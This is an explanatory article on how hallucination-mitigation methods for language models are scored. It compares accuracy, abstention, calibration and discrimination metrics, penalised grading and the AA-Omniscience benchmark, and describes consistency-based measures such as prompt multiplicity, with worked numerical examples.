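# Consistency-based scores for judging hallucination mitigation in language models

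## Hallucination, certainty and consistency in factual question answering

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the more likely tokens. Training on huge amounts of text shapes these probabilities so that the model can answer many factual questions. It also produces false answers, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent style as the true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe them as confident, plausible falsehoods and note that they persist even in state-of-the-art models.

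Developers have many remedies for hallucination and need a way to tell which ones work. They usually judge them by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, or by how well the model's certainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Both measures can improve while the model keeps repeating some errors with great confidence. Some researchers therefore also score consistency, which is whether a model gives the same answer when they repeat or reword the question.

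### Marking an answer

Hallucination here means a factually wrong answer to a question that has a known correct answer. The word is also used more broadly, for example for a summary that contradicts the document it summarises. The setting is closed-book question answering, in which the model receives only the question and has to answer from what it learned in training. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced the term "closed-book question answering" and likened the model to a student sitting a closed-book exam.

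Much of the research draws its questions from two datasets. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* by collecting about 95,000 enthusiast-written questions, with their answers, from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Where the answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, the other names that Wikipedia lists for it also count as correct.

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from real, anonymised Google searches, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", and had annotators mark the answer ("jet-black") on a Wikipedia page. The public release has about 307,000 training examples, and the annotation showed that real questions often have several acceptable answers. Both datasets came with supporting documents, which researchers leave out in closed-book tests.

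One TriviaQA question is "The Java Trench is part of which ocean?", and its reference answer is "Indian Ocean". In the standard procedure, which Roberts and colleagues followed, a script converts the model's answer and the reference to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the two strings match. "The Indian Ocean." matches, while "Pacific Ocean" does not and counts as a hallucination. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of errors that models make with high certainty, treats any answer that differs from the reference as a hallucination.

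String matching tends to undercount correct answers. When Roberts and colleagues read through 150 Natural Questions answers that the script had marked wrong, they found that only 62% were wrong. Some of the others differed from the reference only in wording ("April 15th" for "April 15"). In other cases the reference list was incomplete. For example, annotators had recorded only "florida" as the place where the US launches space shuttles, so an answer naming the Kennedy launch complex was marked wrong. The remaining questions had no definite answer without a date or a source article. Simhi and colleagues checked forty answers in the same way and found one that the script had marked too strictly. Part of the difference is probably because they kept only questions with reference answers of at most five tokens and dropped Natural Questions items with more than one answer.

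This kind of marking mistake is especially harmful in research on consistency. When a model correctly names the Kennedy launch complex every time, the script records the model as repeating the same error.

### Withholding an answer or changing it

A mitigation method is anything added to a model to reduce its false answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that if the share of questions a model answers stays fixed, the error rate among its answers can fall in only two ways. Either the model generates fewer wrong answers, or the system gets better at identifying and withholding wrong ones. Mitigation methods fall into the same two groups.

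Abstention means that the system declines to answer instead of giving an answer that may be wrong. The simplest way to decide when to abstain is to use a certainty threshold. The developer computes a certainty score for each answer and lets through only the answers that score above a chosen cut-off.

A probe does the same job using the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. To build a probe, researchers ask the model many questions, record the activations at the end of each answer, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. Simhi and colleagues, for example, fit a logistic regression to activations from the fifteenth layer. A system that uses a probe abstains whenever the probe predicts an error.

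Abstention withholds wrong answers but does not correct them. A system with a perfect error detector would never give a false answer, but it would still leave all the hard questions unanswered. A model can also appear accurate by answering very few questions. If it answers only the 5% it is surest about, it may well be 99% accurate on them.

The other methods try to improve the model's answer. Retrieval finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. Steering changes the model's activations during generation. Researchers average the activations that accompanied correct answers, subtract the average for wrong answers, and add a scaled copy of the difference to the activations when the model answers a new question. Steering gives the model no new information, so Simhi and colleagues reason that it can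 help only when the model has already learned the fact.

Prompting changes the instructions around the question, for instance by telling the model to be accurate. Some prompts aim to make the answer more truthful, while others lead the model to abstain by asking it to reflect on its answer.

### Three ways to measure certainty

Certainty is how strongly a model favours its answer. Researchers measure it from token probabilities or from the agreement among several sampled answers. Certainty can be high even when the answer is false.

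The measure of certainty that takes the least compute is the probability of the first answer token. If the model gives "Indian" a probability of 0.55 as the first token of its answer, its certainty is 0.55.

A related measure is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at that point. If "Indian" has a probability of 0.55 and "Pacific" has 0.40, the gap is 0.15, which indicates a near tie. If the second token had only 0.05, the gap would be 0.50, even though the probability of "Indian" had not changed. Both measures use only the first token, which can be misleading. An answer may open with "The", which reveals little, and "George Washington" and "George Eliot" may well begin with the same token.

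Semantic entropy takes whole answers into account. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed it because a model can spread its probability over several wordings of one answer and so appear more uncertain than it is. The calculation has three steps. The researcher first samples several answers to the same prompt, letting chance play a part in the choice of tokens so that the answers can differ. A second language model then sorts the answers into groups by meaning: two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. The last step is to compute how spread out the groups are, with the standard formula for entropy:

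SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) · ln p(c | x)

Here x is the prompt, the sum runs over the meaning groups c, and p(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. Low entropy means high certainty. Adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group gives p(c | x). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also give a version for models whose probabilities are unavailable, in which p(c | x) is the share of samples that fall into the group. They draw ten samples per question.

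Suppose that seven of ten sampled answers to the Java Trench question name the Indian Ocean, in whatever wording, and three name the Pacific. The shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and

SE = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61

If all ten answers named the same ocean, whether the Indian Ocean or the Pacific, the entropy would be 0, the value for complete certainty. An even split between two groups gives ln 2, about 0.69, and ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, about 2.30. Swapping the groups, so that seven answers name the Pacific and three the Indian Ocean, leaves the entropy at 0.61 because the formula depends only on the sizes of the groups.

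Published values are not always comparable. Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy with an unweighted average of −ln p over the groups, and Simhi and colleagues print the same expression. For the shares of 0.7 and 0.3, this average is 0.78. When nine answers fall in one group and one in the other, it rises to 1.20, whereas the standard entropy falls to 0.33. The unweighted formula can therefore make a model look less certain when one answer in ten differs from the rest than when three do.

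Sorting the answers into groups is another weak point. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the year 1998 and others the full date, 1 October 1998. The software put them into separate groups, so the entropy was high even though the answers did not conflict.

### Consistency and correctness

Sample consistency means that a model gives the same answer when run several times on the same prompt. Semantic entropy in effect measures how consistent the answers are. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of inconsistency in which a model was asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. With identical instructions, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

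Prompt consistency means getting the same answer when the question is framed or formatted differently. A model can answer one prompt the same way every time and still lack prompt consistency. Simhi and colleagues put the Java Trench question to the model Mistral-7B six times with one prompt, once choosing the most likely token at every step and five times with some randomness. All six answers were "Indian Ocean". They then used a prompt that opened with an instruction to keep replies grounded in facts, and the answer changed to "Pacific Ocean". The instruction may not be the whole cause, because the second prompt also had one worked example instead of three.

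Correctness is also separate from consistency. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes two models that made the same mistake on a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B's answer varied. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a version further trained to follow instructions, always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark run would have recorded the same error for both models.

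Errors can also vary from sample to sample. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

Together with an easy question from Farquhar and colleagues, about the country whose national music is fado, these examples fill all four combinations:

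| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Fado: "Portugal" in every sample | Lyme disease: tetracycline in every ordering of the options |
| **Inconsistent** | Sotorasib: KRAS G12C in the sample that counts, G12D in another | Birthday: three samples, three wrong dates |

Repeating a question can show whether a model's answers are consistent, but judging whether they are correct requires a reference answer or another outside source. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They propose semantic entropy for detecting confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a misconception.

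The lower left cell is a problem for benchmarks, which give full marks to a right answer that another run or prompt would have changed. Ganesh and colleagues argue that a right answer that depends on the prompt deserves as much caution as a wrong answer that does, and they class both as randomness. This seems fair as a judgement about how far to rely on a model, though someone who asks only once and gets the right answer is still correctly informed. They measure how common this dependence is using ambiguity, the share of benchmark questions for which at least one change of prompt changes the answer.

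An error that recurs across many samples of one prompt may disappear under another prompt, so the term "repeated error" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the error recurred across samples or across prompts. In the Java Trench case, Mistral-7B could reliably name the right ocean, but changing the prompt was enough to make it name the wrong one. A confident error on a known fact is a wrong answer that a model gives with high certainty to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

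## What accuracy and certainty-based scores leave out

Most scores for mitigation methods are totals or averages over all of a model's answers. Two methods can therefore get the same score even if one removes the model's confident errors and the other does not.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 60 are confident errors on known facts, and the model is less certain of the other 240. A developer adds method A, which withholds 35 right answers and 206 wrong ones, including 200 of the less certain errors and only 6 of the confident ones. Method B also withholds 35 right answers and 206 wrong ones, but those 206 include all 60 confident errors.

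| | No method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 700 | 665 | 665 |
| Confident errors on known facts given | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| Other errors given | 240 | 40 | 94 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 70% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Correct decisions to answer or withhold | 70% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Confident errors removed | – | 10% | 100% |

### Accuracy, with and without abstentions

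Computing accuracy requires only one mark per question. An abstention counts the same as a wrong answer, so withholding answers can lower the score but never raise it. Method A removes more than two thirds of the false answers, but accuracy falls from 70% to 66.5%.

A method that changes answers can raise accuracy, but the increase doesn't show which kind of error the method corrected. If it corrected 100 of the 240 less certain errors and none of the confident ones, accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%. Researchers still use accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) measure mitigation by accuracy because higher accuracy generally means fewer hallucinations. When the model always answers, higher accuracy does mean fewer hallucinations in total, but one kind of error may stay as common as before.

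Accuracy on answered questions is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers given, excluding abstentions. For method A, it is 665 out of 759, or 87.6%. It can differ a good deal from overall accuracy. On a factual benchmark from Google, the 2025 model GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and scored 55.7% overall but 64.3% on those it attempted, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

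This score goes up whenever the withheld answers are worse on average than the ones that remain. The easiest bad answers to find are those the model is unsure about, so a developer can improve the score a lot without removing the confident errors. Under method A, confident errors on known facts rise from 20% of all errors (60 of 300) to 57% (54 of 94). Users see far fewer false answers, but the model strongly favours most of those that remain.

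A third way to judge a method that withholds answers is to count its correct decisions, which are the right answers it gives plus the wrong answers it withholds. Method A makes the correct decision on 871 of 1,000 questions. This figure needs a baseline, because a system that never withheld an answer would score 70%. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of this problem when comparing automatic hallucination detectors in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. Two of the detectors labelled every output in some datasets a hallucination. Their labels still closely matched those of much better detectors, because most outputs in those datasets were hallucinations.

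### Scores built on certainty

The remaining standard scores need a mark and a certainty score for each answer. Suppose the model in the example has a certainty of 0.9 on 600 of its answers and 0.4 on the other 400. The answers at 0.9 consist of 540 right answers and the 60 confident errors. Those at 0.4 consist of 160 right answers and the 240 other errors.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far certainty departs from the actual chance of being right. The researcher sorts answers into bins by certainty, compares the average certainty in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the gaps:

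ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of right answers in the bin and conf(b) is their average certainty. A value of 0 is best. In the example, 90% of the answers with certainty 0.9 and 40% of those with certainty 0.4 are right, so the ECE is 0. If a method corrected all 60 confident errors, every answer in the first bin would be right, the gap between accuracy and certainty there would be 0.1, and the ECE would worsen from 0 to 0.06.

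A low ECE therefore does not mean that a model makes few errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, must make some errors if it is well calibrated, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

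Calibration also does not help much in deciding which answers to withhold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) contrasts calibration with discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by their certainty. In the paper's example, a model assigns a certainty of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers cannot be identified from their certainty.

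AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher certainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The example model scores 0.79.

That figure is an average over two very different groups of errors. When the calculation uses only the 240 less certain errors, the AUROC is 0.89. With only the 60 confident errors it is 0.39, worse than chance, because none of the right answers has a higher certainty than they do and many have a lower one. The overall score weights each group by its share of the errors:

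0.8 × 0.886 + 0.2 × 0.386 ≈ 0.79

The fewer confident errors there are, the less they count, however badly the certainty score ranks them.

The area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC), which Farquhar and colleagues introduced with their tests of semantic entropy, is closer to how a system with a threshold works. The researcher ranks the answers by certainty and computes accuracy on only the most certain ones. Doing this for every possible share of answers kept gives a curve, and AURAC is its average height. In the example, accuracy is 90% when the system keeps up to 600 of the most certain answers. It then declines gradually to 70% as the system keeps the rest, which gives an AURAC of 0.85.

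Two hypothetical improvements show how much we can learn from these scores. The first ranks all 240 less certain errors below every correct answer and leaves the 60 confident errors where they were. The second moves those 60 errors into the less certain group and changes nothing else.

| | AUROC | AURAC |
|---|---|---|
| Original certainty scores | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 240 less certain errors ranked below every right answer | 0.88 | 0.88 |
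| 60 confident errors moved to the less certain group | 0.89 | 0.92 |

AUROC hardly distinguishes the two cases. AURAC separates them better, because the system keeps its most certain answers at almost every cut-off, so an error among them lowers nearly the whole curve, but it still rises in both cases. AURAC also depends on how many answers are right. If 700 out of 1,000 are right, even a perfect ranking scores only 0.95. A method that corrects answers can therefore improve AURAC without making certainty any more informative.

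None of these scores depends on whether the model otherwise knows the fact. ECE, AUROC and AURAC would be the same even if all 60 errors concerned facts that the model never learned.

### Grading that penalises wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize accuracy for rewarding guessing. Under the usual marking, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than abstaining. They imagine two models that are identical except that one abstains when uncertain and the other guesses. The guessing model scores higher, even though the abstaining model never hallucinates. Developers who use such tests to select and train models will therefore tend to get models that guess.

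Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale and may give partial credit, though admitting ignorance can still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests would change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Search tools don't remove the incentive, since a guess can still earn points when a search fails to settle the question.

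Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of one point and a target of 0.9 gives nine. For 0.75 the formula gives three, although the paper prints two. Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Stating the target openly matters, they argue, because one model can then be best at every target, whereas a hidden penalty forces developers to guess how cautious their model should be.

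The penalty makes abstention worthwhile, but it doesn't identify which errors remain. Methods A and B both produce 665 right and 94 wrong answers, so they tie at any penalty. The penalty also mainly discourages errors that the model is already unsure about. Suppose the example model follows its certainty scores perfectly under a target of 0.75. It withholds the 400 answers with certainty 0.4 and gives the 600 with certainty 0.9, for a score of 540 − 3 × 60 = 360. Answering everything would have scored −200. The model has done as well as its certainty scores allow, but it still makes all 60 confident errors, which are now its only errors.

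Raising the target to 0.95 removes the confident errors, but only because the model then abstains on every question. A model that was better at spotting its confident errors would score higher under the penalty, but the same progress on other errors would raise the score just as much. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish between errors of different magnitudes or degrees of uncertainty.

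### A current benchmark

AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, puts a fixed penalty into practice. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tools. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

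100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of abstentions. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. A model that abstained on everything would score 0. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, that would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested, because only three scored above zero.

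The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. In the invented example, methods A and B both have a hallucination rate of 28%, and both raise the main score from 40 to 57.

A model that knows little can reach a very low hallucination rate by abstaining. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis.

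In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with a new set of 3,000, dropping those that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. That autumn, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and under 5% wrongly, so Fable 5.1 gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

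A net score can hide a change in errors, as a September 2026 comparison on the older questions shows. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for its successor, Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers went from about 22.0% of all questions to 23.8%. These changes amount to roughly 110 more right answers and 110 more wrong ones on 6,000 questions, and the two models' main scores were level. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

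Publishing accuracy and the hallucination rate next to the net score makes such changes visible. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also weights them separately in the company's overall ranking of models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. But all of these figures come from the same four counts, and each model answers each question only once. For the original version, Jackson and colleagues justified the single run by repeating the test ten times on a sample of models and finding that the main score barely changed. That is a good reason to trust the total, but the total would be equally stable whether a model repeated the same wrong answers every time or made similar numbers of errors on different questions in each run.

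### Plotting utility against error rate

Yona and colleagues recommend against single-number summaries for judging methods that try to eliminate hallucinations. They object to ECE because it hides poor discrimination, and to AUROC because it doesn't show how many right answers a system must withhold to reach a particular error rate. They prefer to show the whole trade-off by plotting, for every possible cut-off, the error rate among the answers given against utility, the share of the model's right answers that the system still gives.

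Yona and colleagues simulate a well-calibrated model with an initial error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the system has to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95. Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues conclude that models may lack the information needed to separate all their errors from their correct answers, and that most past gains have come from models encoding more facts.

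Lowering the error rate seems to sacrifice fewer right answers in newer models. Among answers that were fully right or wrong, the implied error rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is about 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon, yet Carbon gives only about 14% fewer right answers. The comparison is rough because it uses two models with different knowledge rather than two cut-offs for one model. Still, the gap in right answers is much smaller than we would expect from the simulation.

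The curve also shows the difference between two changes that developers both describe as "reducing hallucinations". One is raising the cut-off so that the system abstains more often, which moves it to another point on the same curve and loses right answers. The other is improving the curve itself, so that the system keeps more right answers at the same error rate. Yona and colleagues therefore ask researchers to compare methods at a fixed error rate rather than rely on claims such as "95% accuracy", which describe a single point.

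Method A passes this test. Its error rate is 12.4% (94 out of 759), and it keeps 95% of the right answers. A plain cut-off on the example model's certainty, set to give the same error rate, would keep only about 79%. However, Method A still leaves 54 of the 60 confident errors in place. Method B lies at the same point on the plot.

The full curve does show that some errors survive even the strictest cut-off, which an ECE of 0 or an AUROC of 0.79 would not. If the example system ranks answers by certainty alone, no cut-off can bring its error rate below 10%, because a tenth of its most certain answers are wrong. A researcher who plots only error rates above 12% would miss this limit.

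The curve also doesn't show what caused the surviving errors, and different causes call for different remedies. An error might reflect a misconception in the training data, a fact that has changed since training, or an incomplete list of reference answers like the one for the Kennedy launch complex. The model might also get the same fact right when the question is asked in another form. If a method ranks answers with a probe instead of the model's own certainty, the confident errors may lie anywhere along the curve, so two probes could produce identical curves while removing different errors.

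Yona and colleagues call errors that a model makes with real confidence "honest mistakes" and hold that only adding knowledge can fix them. That seems right for facts the model never learned, but less so for known facts, which the model gets right under other conditions. They propose having models express doubt in words that match their internal certainty, but this would not catch confident errors on known facts either. By their standard, a model should express confidence only if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and a model that repeats a false answer every time meets that standard.

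They also consider the opposing view that models hold an internal record of what is true and that researchers only need better probes to read it. They doubt that such a record covers every rare fact. This view looks more plausible for known facts, since the right answer is at least somewhere in the model. But an improved curve would not settle whether it is correct, because the improvement could come entirely from other errors.

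To find out whether a method removes confident errors on known facts, a researcher has to identify those errors before applying the method. The researcher can then draw a separate curve for them or report the share removed, as the CM-Score does. Identifying these errors takes more than one answer per question, because a single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model would have answered correctly under another prompt.

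## Measuring whether an answer survives a change of prompt

The simplest way to get several answers to one question is to change the prompt and ask again. Ganesh and colleagues built an evaluation framework on this idea and called it prompt multiplicity. The name comes from research on conventional classifiers, where "predictive multiplicity" means that several models with about the same accuracy disagree on individual cases. In prompt multiplicity, one model gives conflicting answers under different prompts.

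Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under two prompts and gets 350 right each time, for an accuracy of 35%. If it gets only 200 questions right under both prompts, at least 300 of its answers changed with the prompt.

### Ambiguity and prompt self-consistency

The procedure uses a model G and a benchmark of n multiple-choice questions. The researcher prepares a set of prompt structures, which are different ways of presenting the same question, for example with the options in another order. The model answers every question under every prompt structure, and its choice for question x_k under prompt structure p_i is written G(p_i(x_k)).

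Ambiguity, the share of questions whose answer changes with the prompt, is then

α = (1/n) Σ max 1[G(p_i(x_k)) ≠ G(p_j(x_k))]

The sum runs over the questions and the maximum over all pairs of prompts. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same. So a question counts in full if any two prompts produce different answers, even if the other 48 of 50 prompts all produce the same answer.

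Ambiguity tends to rise with the number of prompts. If each prompt independently has a 2% chance of producing an unusual answer, a question has an 18% chance of counting as ambiguous with ten prompts and a 64% chance with fifty. Two ambiguity figures are comparable only if the researchers used similar prompts and similar numbers of them.

Prompt self-consistency describes a single question. It is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer:

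SC(x_k) = 1 − Prob[G(p_i(x_k)) ≠ G(p_j(x_k))]

Suppose nine of ten prompts lead to one answer and the tenth to another. If we draw the two prompts with replacement, the chance that both come from the nine is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance of drawing the tenth twice is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the self-consistency is 0.82. With a split of eight to two, it is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

Ganesh and colleagues classify a question as prompt-agnostic if it scores at least 0.8 and as prompt-sensitive otherwise. The nine-to-one split passes and the eight-to-two split fails. Ganesh and colleagues don't specify whether they draw with replacement, but drawing two different prompts would give 0.80 and 0.64, so the classifications would be the same. With larger sets of prompts, the most common answer has to come up about 89% of the time to reach the threshold.

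### Three classes in place of right and wrong

Combining this threshold with correctness gives three classes. A stable right answer is prompt-agnostic factuality, a stable wrong answer is a prompt-agnostic error, and everything else is randomness. With ten prompts, for example:

| Answers under ten prompts | Self-consistency | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer 9 times, a wrong one once | 0.82 | Prompt-agnostic factuality |
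| One wrong answer 9 times, the right one once | 0.82 | Prompt-agnostic error |
| Right answer 8 times, one wrong answer twice | 0.68 | Randomness |
| One wrong answer 8 times, the right one twice | 0.68 | Randomness |
| Three wrong answers, 4, 3 and 3 times | 0.34 | Randomness |

The classes differ in their harms and remedies. An answer that changes with the prompt can confuse people or let someone pick whichever version suits them, but an uncertainty measure might flag it. A stable error spreads misinformation, and Ganesh and colleagues expect dealing with it to require an outside source or better training data.

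In *SCORE*, a framework for testing robustness, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) consider a model that repeats its wrong answers "arguably preferable" to one with similar accuracy whose wrong answers vary. That seems reasonable for a developer, who can find a stable error once and correct for it. It is less reasonable for a user who asks again to check an answer, because the repetition looks like confirmation.

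Ganesh and colleagues classify a correct but unstable answer as randomness because the next prompt may produce a false one. They therefore don't have to decide whether the model has learned the fact or is only guessing.

However, the classification treats the third and fourth rows of the table alike, although their risks are very different. If a mitigation method raised the number of right answers to a question from two in ten to eight in ten, the question would still count as randomness, even though the chance of a false answer had fallen from 80% to 20%. A ninth right answer would move it into the best class. The three shares are therefore more useful alongside the average accuracy than in place of it.

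### Results on eight benchmarks

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models from six families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For most benchmarks, the software computed the perplexity of each answer option, which measures how improbable the text is according to the model. It then adjusted the perplexity for length and chose the option with the lowest value. The models did not write out their answers on any of the benchmarks.

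How the researchers varied the prompt depended on the benchmark. In TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, six worked examples precede every question, and the researchers put these in 50 different orders. For HotpotQA and the medical questions of Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options 20 times. Wiki-FACTOR, where the task is to find the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, has neither examples nor listed options, so they used ten automatic paraphrases. For the other four benchmarks (CommonsenseQA, FEVER, True-False and a multiple-choice version of TriviaQA), they drew new worked examples for each of 50 prompts.

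On Med-HALT, two Meta models had almost the same accuracy but very different ambiguity. Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy and Llama3-8B-Instruct 34.6%, and accuracy varied little between orderings for either model (standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.23 percentage points). Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on 61% of the questions, and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 31%.

These figures also give a minimum for the number of repeated errors. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave one answer in all 20 orderings on 69% of the questions. It cannot have been right every time on more than 34.6% of them, since that was its average accuracy. On at least 34% of the questions, then, it chose the same wrong option 20 times out of 20, which is more than half of its errors. For Llama2-13B-Chat the same subtraction guarantees only 4%. The table applies it to four of the models:

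| | Med-HALT: accuracy | Ambiguity | Same wrong answer every time, at least | TruthfulQA: accuracy | Ambiguity | Same wrong answer every time, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% | 4% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 45% |
| Llama3-8B | 40.1% | 48.3% | 11% | 28.9% | 18.5% | 52% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% | 34% | 39.3% | 17.1% | 43% |
| OPT-30B | 28.3% | 50.0% | 21% | 22.6% | 23.4% | 54% |

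Most errors on TruthfulQA are prompt-agnostic. For each of the 16 models, at least two thirds of the errors were the same wrong answer under all 50 prompts. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's design. When asked who first refused to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose the famous Rosa Parks instead of the correct answer, Claudette Colvin. Its unstable answers on Med-HALT often involved numbers. When asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, it chose one, two, three or four depending on the order of the options.

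Part of the contrast may come from the method, since reordering six worked examples leaves the question unchanged, whereas shuffling options changes the text the model chooses from. These results don't show how stable the TruthfulQA errors would be if the questions were reworded.

Some stable "errors" also point to faults in the benchmarks. Med-HALT contains questions about images that the models never receive. In a TruthfulQA question about Americans who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, the option "Richard Feynman and Enrico Fermi" is marked wrong, although Fermi became a US citizen. If a model picks this option under every prompt, its answer is counted as a prompt-agnostic error.

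Low ambiguity also doesn't mean that a model is accurate. On FEVER, where the model judges whether a claim is true, Bloom-7.1B had an ambiguity of only 0.6% but an accuracy of 50%, probably because it gave nearly every claim the same verdict. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared answers across six wordings of each question and also found that highly consistent models often had low accuracy.

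The effect of further training also varies by model. The instruction-following version of Llama3-8B was more stable on Med-HALT than the base model, but less accurate. In the Llama 2 family, the chat versions were less stable than their base models. Ambiguity was 62% for the smaller base model and 70% for its chat version.

Ganesh and colleagues repeated the classification with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, which moved some questions between classes but didn't change the main patterns. Other limits are harder to address: every test was multiple choice, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody checked whether the Wiki-FACTOR paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals. A changed answer may be correct if the paraphrase changed the question.

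### Is the instability real?

Scoring answer options by probability may also exaggerate how much prompts matter. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates each. With probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote out its answer and a second language model marked it, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity results largely from how answers are marked.

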